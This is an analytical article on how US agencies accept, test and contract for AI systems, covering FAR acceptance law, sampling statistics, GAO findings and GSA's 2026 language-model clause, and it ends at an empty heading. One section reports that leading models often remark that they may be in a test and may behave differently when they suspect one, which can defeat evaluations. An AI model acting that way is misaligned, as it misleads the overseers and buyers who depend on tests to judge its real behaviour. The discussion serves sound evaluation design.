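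### The legal effect of acceptance

Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of goods for the government, or approves a service as full or partial performance of the contract. Until then the government keeps its usual rights to inspect and reject, and its contracting officer should ordinarily reject anything with a serious defect. The contractor usually gets a chance to correct the defect first, within the delivery schedule.

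If the agency needs the work urgently, the officer can accept it despite the defect once technical staff have advised that the work is safe and will do its job. The officer must then obtain a price cut or something else of value. The officer can also accept the work conditionally, requiring the contractor to fix the defect by a set date. The agency then normally withholds enough of the payment to cover the repair.

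After acceptance, most of these rights end. Under the standard clause for fixed-price goods, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), acceptance is conclusive unless the government can show a latent (hidden) defect, fraud, or a gross mistake amounting to fraud. The contract can add exceptions, usually a warranty. If an exception applies, the government can require the contractor to repair or replace the goods, or to repay part of the price. If the contractor does neither, the officer can send a notice giving it at least 10 days to comply. If it still doesn't, the government can repair the goods itself and charge the contractor.

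An Army purchase of thermal sights for armoured vehicles shows how firm this rule is. The Army declined Raytheon's offer of a two-year warranty and accepted the last sights in July 2013. The vehicles' manufacturer reported 73 problems between 2012 and 2015, including power faults and damaged threads. In 2018 the Army claimed $6.3 million for defects and late delivery. In *Raytheon Company* (Melnick, 2020), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals rejected the defects claim without a trial, because the Army had never told Raytheon that it was revoking its acceptance, and its first letter of complaint, in December 2017, came too late to count as a revocation.

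An agency can also lose its right to reject by waiting. Inside Government Contracts' *Accepting What You Can't Change* (2021) describes a case in which the Defense Logistics Agency received the wrong parts in December 2018 but did not reject them until January 2020, after considering the supplier's request to change the contract. The Board held that the agency had waited too long and had to accept the parts. An agency that keeps using a faulty AI assistant while it discusses a fix with the supplier takes a similar risk.

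### Passing the test and failing later

A product can pass every test in a contract and still be defective. Stewart & Stevenson sold the Army 11,345 trucks under a contract whose tests included a 20,000-mile reliability run, and the Army admitted that the company had not failed any of them. Driveshafts began to break in late 1997. Engineers from both sides traced the failures to vibration at speeds within the trucks' normal range, and the Army limited the trucks to 30 miles an hour. The two sides estimated that refitting the trucks would cost about $40 million.

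In *Stewart & Stevenson Services, Inc.* (Ting, 2000), the Board refused the company's request to end the case in its favour. The Board reasoned that if passing the tests proved there were no defects, the government could never use the exception for latent (hidden) defects. It did not decide who should pay. The Army had accepted 3,345 of the trucks only conditionally, and for those it could still demand correction of any defect, hidden or not. For the other 8,000 or so, it had to show that an inspection made with ordinary care would not have found the fault. The company cited a Defense Department report that a fairly standard and inexpensive vibration test would probably have found it, but an Army engineer disagreed.

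AI suppliers will probably make the same argument. Suppose an agency tests a benefits assistant on 300 questions before accepting it. If the assistant gets one answer in 20 wrong, the test would almost certainly have revealed this, so the agency could hardly call the defect hidden later. If the assistant states a wrong appeal deadline once in 1,000 answers, the test would miss the error about 74 percent of the time, and the agency could plausibly claim that the defect was hidden. An agency that ran no tests would probably struggle to make that claim about either defect.

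The truck case also shows why a contract should state the requirement separately from the test. The trucks had to maintain set speeds on set slopes, and the specification described its tests as the minimum needed to check this. In an earlier case, a court held that the government can't impose a stricter test or standard than the one in the contract. If an AI contract requires only a score of 90 percent on a set of questions, a system that reaches it has arguably met the contract, however it behaves afterwards. The agency is better protected if the contract allows at most one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers to the public and treats the test as one way of checking this.

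Vague requirements cause trouble even when a product fails its tests. The Department of Commerce ordered a radar antenna for measuring ocean currents. It agreed to seven contract modifications and seven extensions, and the antenna failed two acceptance tests. Judge Borwick called the resulting dispute "an object lesson in how imprecise specifications and haphazard contract administration" can prolong the agony for both sides.

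These cases concern goods, but agencies mostly buy AI as a service, as in most of the contracts that GAO reviewed for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The standard clause for fixed-price services, *52.246-4 Inspection of Services-Fixed-Price* (1996), is more favorable to the buyer. It has no paragraph that makes acceptance final, and it lets the government inspect throughout the contract and cut the price if redoing poor work would not fix the problem. An agency that approves an AI assistant's work in March should therefore still be able to object to the work it does in April.

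But many AI systems are also commercial products, and for those the FAR requires agencies to rely on the supplier's own testing before delivery. The FAR Council's rewritten *Part 46* (2025) keeps this rule. Under the FAR's *12.402 Acceptance*, the usual acceptance terms for commercial purchases are based on the assumption that the buyer can trust the supplier's assurances, and they are generally suitable for simple products. Where those terms do not fit a complex product or a critical use, the contracting officer must write in other inspection procedures. An AI system that advises people on their benefits seems to be a complex product with a critical use, so its buyer has good grounds to add a test.

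SamSearch, a site that explains federal contract clauses, notes that a commercial buyer keeps limited rights after acceptance but must use them promptly, and before the item materially changes. This second condition is awkward for hosted models because the supplier may update them every few weeks, and an update could end the buyer's rights. A judge might not let a supplier benefit from its own update, but it would be safer for the contract to say that supplier updates do not end those rights.

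### Acceptance sampling

Military buyers had to decide how much to test long before AI, because they could not fire every cartridge in a shipment to see whether it worked. They test a random sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories largely developed the statistics, and in 1950 the US military issued a standard based on such methods, MIL-STD-105. It replaced this with a very similar civilian standard in 1995.

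The standard's tables give an inspector the sample size and the number of defects to allow. Suppose a batch contains 2,000 parts and the buyer considers a defect rate of 1 percent acceptable. Under ordinary inspection, the inspector checks a sample of 125 parts and accepts the batch if three or fewer are defective.

| True share of defective parts | Chance that the buyer accepts the batch |
|---|---|
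| 1% | 96% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 12% |

The seller's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good batch, here about 4 percent for a batch that just meets the standard. The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, here 12 percent if the buyer regards 5 percent defective as bad. For a given sample size, allowing fewer defects lowers the buyer's risk but raises the seller's. Reducing both risks requires a larger sample.

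MIL-STD-105 could work with small samples because military suppliers delivered one batch after another. If inspectors rejected two out of five consecutive batches, they switched to a stricter plan, so they would catch a supplier that regularly sent poor batches. An agency that buys one AI system has a single batch, and has to learn what it needs to know from one test.

### The arithmetic for rare failures

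If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the 3/n rule of thumb shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. This is because a system that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 tests about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). At 50,000 enquiries a month, a failure rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 500 wrong answers a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agency needs 2,995 tests without a failure.

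That test is hard on the seller. A system that fails once in 2,000 answers, half the allowed rate, would pass 2,995 tests without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. The agency can be fairer by running more tests and allowing some failures. Each of these three plans leaves the agency with a 5 percent risk of accepting a system that fails once in 1,000 answers.

| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the system fails 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it fails 1 in 10,000 |
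|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| About 7,750 | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| About 31,400 | 22 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

If an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, the first plan takes about 250 hours and the third about 2,600, more than a year of one person's work. Software can do some of the judging, but then the agency has to measure how often it is wrong. Most suppliers would presumably resist the first plan or ask for several attempts at it.

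Allowing several attempts would weaken the test. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing on the first try. If the agency tests it ten times, with new questions each time, and the supplier's changes between tests don't help, the chance that the system passes at least once is about 40 percent. Reusing the old questions would be worse, because the supplier could fix only the answers that had failed. The FAR's clause for goods helps a little, since the contractor must disclose an earlier rejection and the government can charge it for retesting. An AI contract could also cap the number of attempts or require a larger test after each failure.

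### Tests have to resemble real use

All of these figures are valid only if the tests are a random sample of what the system will face. An inspector can draw a random sample of cartridges from a shipment, but a tester can't sample the enquiries an AI system will receive next year because they don't exist yet.

Suppose an assistant gets 1 simple question in 10,000 wrong but 1 complicated question in 50, such as one from a claimant with two jobs and a child abroad. If 2 percent of the test questions are complicated, it will get about 1 test question in 2,000 wrong. If 20 percent of real questions are complicated, it will get about 1 in 245 wrong. Even a perfectly run test could therefore understate the error rate by a factor of eight. The agency would be safer testing the two types separately and combining the error rates once it knows the real mix, but it would have to think of the types before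 testing.

The tests also have to be independent. Asking 300 questions in ten versions each does not amount to 3,000 independent tests, because a model that misunderstands a rule is likely to fail all ten versions of a question about it. The failure rate for ordinary questions is also almost irrelevant to what callers can achieve when they are trying to make the assistant misbehave, because they will look for inputs that work and repeat them.

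### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), reading 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had difficulty choosing tests and getting access to people with the technical skills to help. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they don't show how common these problems are.

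Maven is a Defense Department system that analyses imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess. The department wanted it quickly and at first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they could not hold the suppliers accountable for the weekly deliveries the work depended on. They have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts, and have used small contracts to try several suppliers' products before buying more.

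Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a system that uses generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. They had no time to award a new contract, so they placed an order under an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. As a result, they could not require the supplier to test the system after award, and FEMA had less power over the system's later performance.

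Another FEMA system assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. A model that passes acceptance tests on images of one region may therefore fail in a disaster elsewhere. Officials gave the supplier their findings but did not record them, so FEMA staff in other regions might not have known about these weaknesses. FEMA had extended its use of the supplier for 12 months, but by February 2026 it had retired both systems.

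VA paid a supplier to develop SoKat, a tool that scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis staff could respond. VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Testing SoKat's accuracy alone could not have settled that, since an accurate tool can still add little. VA did not document what it had learned, although it has several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

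GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for, so GSA had nothing to test it against. An agency in this position may accept the chatbot along with the rest of the product without having decided what it should do well. GAO recommended collecting lessons from such purchases, and all four agencies agreed.

### The April 2025 guidance

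On April 3, 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued at least 180 days later, and to contracts renewed after that point. All the contracts in GAO's sample are older, so their gaps are not evidence that the guidance failed. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

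Agencies must test proposed systems before award "to the greatest extent practicable". GAO's summary lists this testing as something the memorandum encourages, and a busy contracting officer will probably read it the same way. Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly after award, for example every quarter or twice a year, and the supplier must provide the access and time to do so.

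Agencies must use data they have defined themselves for independent evaluations. The supplier should not have access to that data, which should resemble the data the system will handle in use as closely as possible. Otherwise, the supplier could prepare for the test, or the results might not reflect how the system performs in use. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but must then monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

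The memorandum also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, and to have the supplier restore the old version if the new one does not meet them.

The guidance sets no sample size or pass mark, so an agency that asked 20 questions every quarter would apparently comply. Even if every answer were correct, that test would rule out only a failure rate above about 14 percent. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops federal technical standards, told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist, so such numbers would be hard to set for the whole government. The agency therefore has to put the numbers in each contract, along with what happens if the system falls short. The budget office strongly encourages performance-based terms, including a surveillance plan, but leaves their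 content to the agency.

Keeping test data secret is also difficult when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the agency has to send the supplier every question. The memorandum requires contracts to ban suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public inputs without the agency's consent, and suggests that agencies consider testing on their own networks. If the model cannot run there, the agency should treat used questions as exposed and write new ones for the next round. It can keep a few old ones to compare results over time.

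### Leaked benchmarks and models that recognise tests

Suppliers often support their claims with scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. The questions, and often the answers, are on the internet, where developers collect much of their training text, so a model may have been trained on them. If a model has memorised 40 percent of a benchmark and would get 80 percent of unfamiliar questions right, it will score 88 percent. A buyer who relies on that score will expect 12 wrong answers per 100 new questions and get 20. Developers try to filter benchmarks out of their training text, but paraphrases and translations are hard to catch, and a buyer generally cannot check whether any remain.

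Keeping test questions secret prevents memorisation, but a model can still recognise a test from its style. System cards (developers' reports on new models) and government evaluations from 2026 describe leading models whose reasoning often includes remarks that they may be in a test. In some evaluations that give models a chance to break rules, such remarks appear in nearly every run.

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and if it does, more testing of the same kind may not reveal the problem. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of test cases and never fails those, but fails some of the cases it takes to be real. A clean run of 3,000 tests then contains only about 300 that are evidence about real use. The agency would think it had shown that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, but it would have shown only that the rate was below 1 in 100.

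How much this matters depends on the test. A model can easily recognise a staged dilemma in which it finds a password and a reason to use it, because real work is seldom so neat. An ordinary question about a housing benefit is much harder to recognise as a test, particularly if the agency takes it from past enquiries and removes the personal details. Acceptance tests of routine accuracy should therefore be more reliable than tests of whether an AI agent would misuse its access to agency systems.

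The most direct way to check an acceptance test is to compare its results with a random sample of the system's real work. If an assistant makes no errors in 3,000 tests and 15 in 3,000 audited conversations, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The agency would not know whether the test questions were unrepresentative or the model had recognised them as a test, but it would know not to rely on the results. The agency can make this comparison only after the system has started work, which is a reason not to make acceptance a single event.

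### Accepting a system gradually

Alternatively, the agency could accept the assistant in stages. It could give the assistant 300 enquiries while staff check every answer before it goes out, then 3,000, and then the whole line. If the assistant fails 1 percent of the time, the first stage will produce about three errors, which staff can catch, whereas the first month of full use would produce 500. The agency can pay part of the price at each stage, and for goods, the truck case suggests that conditional acceptance would preserve its right to demand corrections in the meantime. But the cost of correcting an AI model is hard to estimate, so the parties should fix the withheld sum in advance rather than tie it to the cost of repair.

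Staged acceptance works only if the agency is willing to stop when a stage fails. The Air Force, for example, accepted new F-35s before their software was ready for combat. An agency that has announced a launch date will be tempted to treat a failed stage as something to fix later. The supplier also has to keep the model unchanged between stages, or the evidence from earlier stages no longer applies.

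The agency could instead run the system beside its existing staff for a trial period. Staff answer callers as usual, while the assistant drafts its own answer to each enquiry, which nobody outside the agency sees. Because the enquiries are real, the sample is representative of that period and the inputs contain few signs of a test. The trial also shows whether the new tool is better than what the agency already has, which is what VA wanted to know about SoKat. A requirement of 1 error in 1,000 answers may be unreasonable if staff make 30 errors in the same number.

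The trial can also save expert time, though less than it first appears, because experts need to check some of the answers on which staff and assistant agree. Both may be wrong, for instance if the assistant learned an outdated rule from the staff's past answers. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 3,000 enquiries, and experts find that the assistant was wrong in 30 of those, or 1 percent of all enquiries. If experts also check 300 of the agreed answers and find no errors, the agreed answers could still have an error rate of up to about 1 percent, so the assistant's overall error rate could be nearly 2 percent. The experts would have judged 450 answers instead of 3,000.

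The trial's main weakness is that callers never respond to the assistant, so the agency cannot learn whether they misunderstand its answers, what they ask next, or how they try to trick it. The agency also pays for two systems at once. The trial is therefore a good basis for starting the first stage of live use, but it does not adequately replace that stage.

Acceptance by use case addresses a different problem, that one system does many jobs of unequal importance. Federal rules already grade defects as critical, major or minor according to how dangerous they are and how much they reduce the product's usefulness. An agency could likewise require fewer than 1 error in 100 on questions about opening hours, fewer than 1 in 100 on questions about which documents to send, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 on questions about appeal deadlines. With no failures allowed, that takes 299 tests for each of the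 first two and 2,995 for the third, or 3,593 in all. Applying the strictest standard to all three would take 8,985. FEMA could have limited acceptance of its damage model to the regions and dwelling types on which the model had tested well.

Agencies can start from M-25-22, which requires them to identify early on whether a system is likely to have "high-impact" uses, such as serving as the main basis for decisions about someone's benefits. But a chatbot will try to answer whatever a caller types, and someone who asks about opening hours may go on to ask about an appeal. If the agency has accepted the assistant only for opening hours, the assistant has to pass the second question to a person. The agency should test this handoff too, with a separate sample and a separate limit on failures, and then check the logs for callers or staff using the assistant for tasks it has not passed tests for.

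## The General Services Administration's 2026 clause on language models

An acceptance test covers only the version the agency tested, and a supplier that hosts the model can replace it the following week. The budget office's 2025 memorandum encourages agencies to hold new versions to performance standards but leaves the contract wording to them. The General Services Administration (GSA) has now written some of that wording in clause 552.239-7001, in effect since October 19, 2026. The clause requires suppliers of large language models (LLMs) to report changes that make a system worse, and it lets agencies run their own tests and stop using a model at any time. But it sets no required level of performance, and several of its duties require only that suppliers make an effort.

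### Three kinds of drift

An AI system can drift because its model, its configuration, or the world changes. A supplier changes the model by retraining it, replacing it with a newer one, or switching to a compressed version that costs less to run. The configuration is everything set up around the model, such as the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, the documents it searches, the filters that block some answers, and the rules that send easy questions to a cheaper model. When the world changes and the system stays the same, more of its answers are wrong.

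| What changes | Example in a benefits assistant | Who can prevent it | What the supplier can fairly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | An update makes the assistant worse at appeal deadlines | Whoever runs the model | Testing before release, notice, and a return to the old version |
| The configuration | A new filter blocks questions about disability | Whoever made the change, which may be the agency | The same, for its own changes |
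| The world | The legislature rewrites the benefit rules | Neither party | Checking for it, and updating the system by an agreed date at an agreed price |

A contract can hold the company that runs the model to results for the model and the settings the company controls. The company cannot fairly guarantee accuracy under rules nobody has written yet, but it can agree to load new rules within a set time, such as ten days after receiving them.

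The causes often overlap. Suppose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent in a month when the supplier updated the model and new benefit rules took effect. If the agency can still run the old version on the same enquiries, and that version gets 92 percent right, outside changes account for three of the five points and the update for two. Without the old version, the supplier can attribute the whole drop to the new rules.

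GSA's clause covers changes to the model and its configuration. It requires notice only when a change harms the system's behaviour, so a system that nobody has changed can become badly out of date without triggering this requirement.

### What the clause requires

According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when an agency buys an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar tool, if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It expressly covers document and productivity tools, some of which the budget office's memorandum leaves out. It doesn't cover tools that a contractor uses only internally. The clause probably wouldn't have covered the unrequested chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software until staff started using it.

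Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own documents, including terms that users accept by clicking. This is useful because such terms commonly let a supplier change its service whenever it likes. The clause should also apply to orders placed under a contract that contains it, so an agency that orders in a hurry, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency did, gets these protections without negotiating them.

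Five of its terms bear on how the system behaves:

- **Accuracy.** The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis.
- **Notice.** Within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or degrades performance or truthfulness, the contractor must tell the government. The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found.
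- **Access to the successor.** Before it discontinues or replaces a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 calendar days for a major version, or 15 for a minor one.
- **Testing.** The government may run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The contractor must use best efforts to supply the tools.
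- **Suspension and exit.** The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time. If it terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25 percent of the affected order.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) sets out the terms on successors and testing, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the terms on accuracy, suspension and costs.

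Testing the system "as deployed and configured" is the most valuable part of this wording, because a supplier could otherwise pass a test of the model alone while a filter or routing rule in the agency's own version caused problems. The clause also requires a summary of the system's recorded intermediate steps, including which model handled a request. An agency could then see if a cheaper model had begun answering its callers, as long as the system records this.

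### From the March draft to the final text

GSA released its first draft on March 6, 2026 as part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of long-term contracts from which other agencies order. Suppliers objected at once, and GSA postponed the clause. It published a second draft on June 17, took comments until August 3, and issued the final text in late September. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, differs from the final clause in these ways:

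| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | Any change to the AI service with a material harmful effect | A *material* change with a material harmful effect |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a truthful, neutral system under the Unbiased AI Principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Tools for government tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
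| Suspension | Until the contractor has dealt with performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, without a cap | At most 25 percent of the order |
| Models run by other companies | Contractor answers for the provider's compliance | Contractor must use best efforts to vet subcontractors, and remains responsible for implementing the clause |

The seven-day notice and the 30 and 15 days of access hardly changed between the March and June drafts. The March draft had the same periods and already required only "reasonable effort", though the law firm PilieroMazza called the June access term far less burdensome.

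The biggest cut was to the "Unbiased AI Principles". A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow these principles, and to charge the supplier for decommissioning if the agency ends a contract for noncompliance. The March draft copied the principles into the contract, including a ban on manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The June draft was stricter on this point, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

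Suppliers and civil liberties groups both criticised the principles. BSA, which represents software companies, called them infeasible to implement. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Four groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised the principles as a key concern in a joint letter. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thought the final changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

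GSA dropped the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments, but kept a duty to provide documents about the principles on request and a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says she does not know exactly what that phrase means. A supplier can't test for it either. Like "harmful bias", the phrase is left to whoever applies it to interpret, in this case the government. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the "reasonable efforts" wording on accuracy, which replaced the principles, strikes a better balance, but he thought an official could still use it to coerce a supplier.

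In the June draft, suppliers also won a cap on the decommissioning costs they could owe, as well as written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also removed a March term that barred the system from refusing a lawful government request because of the supplier's own policies. The same subject has caused a much larger dispute between AI developers and the Pentagon.

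The remaining argument was over companies that sell models they do not make. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most sellers do not own or run the model and can answer only for what they control. BSA added that contractors have no power to "flow up" the government's requirements to developers. Nvidia asked for obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The June draft had sorted the companies behind a system into four roles and required attestations from them. In the final text, GSA dropped the roles and imposed the requirements only on subcontractors that handle government data.

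That rule handles drift better than it may seem to, although the argument for it was about data. A company that runs a hosted model necessarily handles the agency's questions and can also change the model. A developer that only publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) sees no government data and cannot alter the copy running on the contractor's computers. The rule does have a gap, because the clause does not require that developer to tell anyone if it later discovers a dangerous flaw.

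The clause now gives the government a broader right to suspend. Under both drafts, it could suspend until the contractor had dealt with performance issues, but the current version does not require a performance problem.

### How the wording would fare in a dispute

Under the final text, both a change and its effect have to be material. Suppose a benefits assistant handles 50,000 enquiries a month, of which 1,000 concern appeal deadlines, and an update raises its error rate on those from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The assistant now misinforms 20 people a month instead of one, and some of them may lose their benefits. Overall accuracy has fallen by less than 0.04 percentage points, so the supplier can plausibly call the effect immaterial, and may add that the update improved everything else.

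The Indiana Supreme Court refused to let IBM offset its failures in this way, but that decision interpreted a different contract under state law. An agency would do better to define "material" in its order. It could count as material any fall of more than one point on its overall test, or any rise in the rate of wrong appeal deadlines above 1 in 1,000. The parties to an order could agree on these numbers under the March draft, which let them supplement its terms on model changes.

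The requirement to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy has the opposite problem, because a poor result alone cannot breach it. If an assistant's error rate doubles, the supplier still complies as long as it trained and tested the assistant sensibly. Justice David did infer IBM's lack of effort from its poor results, but a buyer should not count on a court doing so. The supplier also holds most of the records that show how hard it tried.

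GSA had good reasons for the wording. Every LLM gives some false answers, so a flat duty to be accurate would put every supplier in breach immediately. The clause also has to cover drafting tools and benefits assistants, and no single error rate would suit both. The wording works tolerably as a minimum if the order adds an error rate. Without one, the agency has a promise about the supplier's behaviour but not the system's.

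The accuracy sentence also appears to contain a drafting error. In the March version, its subject was the AI system, which "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". GSA changed the subject to the contractor but kept those words after "and". Read literally, the sentence now requires the contractor to acknowledge uncertainty, and the qualifier about reasonable efforts does not apply to that duty. A judge would probably read it as a duty to build a system that acknowledges uncertainty, but it is less clear whether that duty is absolute.

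A more serious weakness is that the notice period starts only when the supplier identifies the change. Suppose a supplier releases an update on March 1 that makes an extra 1 percent of answers wrong. It notices on April 10, after several customers complain, and tells the agency on April 17. By then the assistant has handled about 77,000 enquiries and given some 770 extra wrong answers, yet the supplier has met its deadline. A supplier that never tests its updates may never identify a change, and so may never have to notify the agency.

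Suppliers can argue for this too. They often discover side effects only after release, and a duty to announce every change in advance would overwhelm agencies with notices. The market research service GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) warned that small firms building on frequently updated platforms might struggle even with the March version. Starting the notice period when the supplier knew *or should have known* would limit the number of notices and remove the incentive to avoid looking for problems. An order could also require the supplier to run an agreed set of tests before each release, to find most problems before callers do.

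An agency can also trigger the supplier's deadline by sending it results from the agency's own tests that show a drop in performance. The supplier could then hardly deny, a week later, that it had identified a problem. It could still argue that the test questions changed and the model did not. To rebut that, the agency needs a way to detect changes in a hosted model without relying on the supplier's word.

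The evaluation window limits how much testing an agency can do. Even the smallest test that can rule out a rate above 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 takes about 250 hours of expert time. Two experts could finish it in 30 calendar days (about 21 working days), but the agency would need three to finish in 15. The longer test, which allows 22 failures and is fairer to the supplier, would take about 16 experts the full 30 days. Most agencies will therefore need to prepare their questions and judges before the window opens, and rely partly on software to grade the answers.

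Unless the order defines a major version, the supplier's own labels also determine how long the window is. A supplier can halve the window by calling a new model "minor", and one that alters the existing model without renaming it may argue that it has not replaced anything. Because the supplier owes only reasonable efforts, an agency may get no window if the supplier has a good excuse.

Resellers will often have one. When another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. This is about as much as a reseller can do. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* pointed out in the spring that prime contractors usually cannot see how the developer builds its model, let alone control it. But it leaves the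 agency with the same problem the clause was meant to solve, with one more company between it and the people who made the change. (American courts have never drawn a firm line between "best" and "reasonable" efforts, so the stronger-sounding phrase may add little.)

An agency that cares about this risk can ask each bidder for the developer's retirement policy and choose accordingly. It could also prefer a bidder that runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. That contractor decides when the model changes, so it can't use the reseller's excuse, but the agency may end up with an older and weaker model.

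### Remedies

The right to suspend use at any time is the strongest power in the clause. The agency can suspend use without proving that anything went wrong, which matters when the fault is hard to verify. The value of this right depends on whether the agency can do without the system for a few weeks. An agency that has reassigned its enquiry-line staff is in something like VA's position with Oracle and will hesitate to suspend use. The March draft also did not settle whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension, and an order should specify this.

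The clause provides no financial remedy between a notice and a suspension when performance gets worse. It has no service credit, no threshold, and no rule that a certain number of bad months amounts to a material breach. The agency can still use its ordinary rights to have a service redone or to reduce the price, and it can write service levels into the order. Without service levels, a supplier whose model slowly gets worse risks little until the agency is dissatisfied enough to stop using it.

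Under the cap, a supplier that loses a $2 million order for cause owes at most $500,000 toward decommissioning. If moving the agency's data, rebuilding its connections to other systems and retraining its staff costs $800,000, the agency pays the other $300,000. The cost of a replacement system appears to fall under the ordinary rules on default instead of the cap, although the parties may well argue about which costs belong where, as IBM and Indiana did for years over a similar question.

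Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and did not have to disclose them. Secrecy stops suppliers from training on the questions, but an agency that terminates for cause has to prove its reasons, and a judge will want to see the questions, the answers and the grading. An agency that refuses to show them has a reason to suspend but may not be able to prove a breach. It could keep most of its questions secret and write part of each test to be disclosed if there is a dispute.

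At the end of a contract, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom models, including backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that expects a dispute should send that instruction before the contract ends, or the supplier may delete the logs that show what the system did.

### European and Australian model clauses

The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It has an annex for stating the system's levels of accuracy, which GSA's clause does not require. A supplier must also correct the system and inform the buyer if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the system no longer conforms. That wording, which comes from the Act, closes much of the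 gap left by GSA's clock, since a supplier that ignored obvious warning signs would be in breach. But the European clauses leave payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract, so adding them to a weak contract makes the supplier's duties clearer without improving the buyer's remedies.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses, and buyers choose the ones that suit the purchase. One group covers suppliers that use AI while delivering another service, a case GSA excluded when it limited its final clause to purchases of AI. This case matters for drift because an agency that buys call handling can see its service change when the contractor's internal model changes. Another group covers AI systems developed for the government, including terms on testing and human oversight. The buyer's protection against later changes depends on which terms it picks and how it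 fills them in, whereas GSA's terms come with the contract.

### The first weeks

GSA set November 6 as the date for adding the clause to Schedule contracts. As a class deviation, the clause stays in force until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, for which GSA has given no dates. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, had asked for a phased start (PSC 2026), but GSA provided little phasing. Contracting officers could use the text as soon as it came out and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

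By early December no suspension, termination or court case under the clause seemed to have become public. This is weak evidence of how well the clause works, since outsiders would hear of a problem only after an agency had found a decline, complained and received an unsatisfactory answer. The first routine occasion for the clause's terms on retiring models has already come. On September 30 Anthropic told developers that it would retire its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead.

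A reseller with the clause in its contract would have had until October 7 to pass the notice on, leaving the agency 54 days. The agency would have had to start by October 31 to get a full 30-day comparison. Zava notes that OpenAI planned to shut down its service for testing models on the same November day, so an agency that ran its tests there would have had to rebuild them in the same weeks.

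## How a buyer can detect that a hosted model has changed

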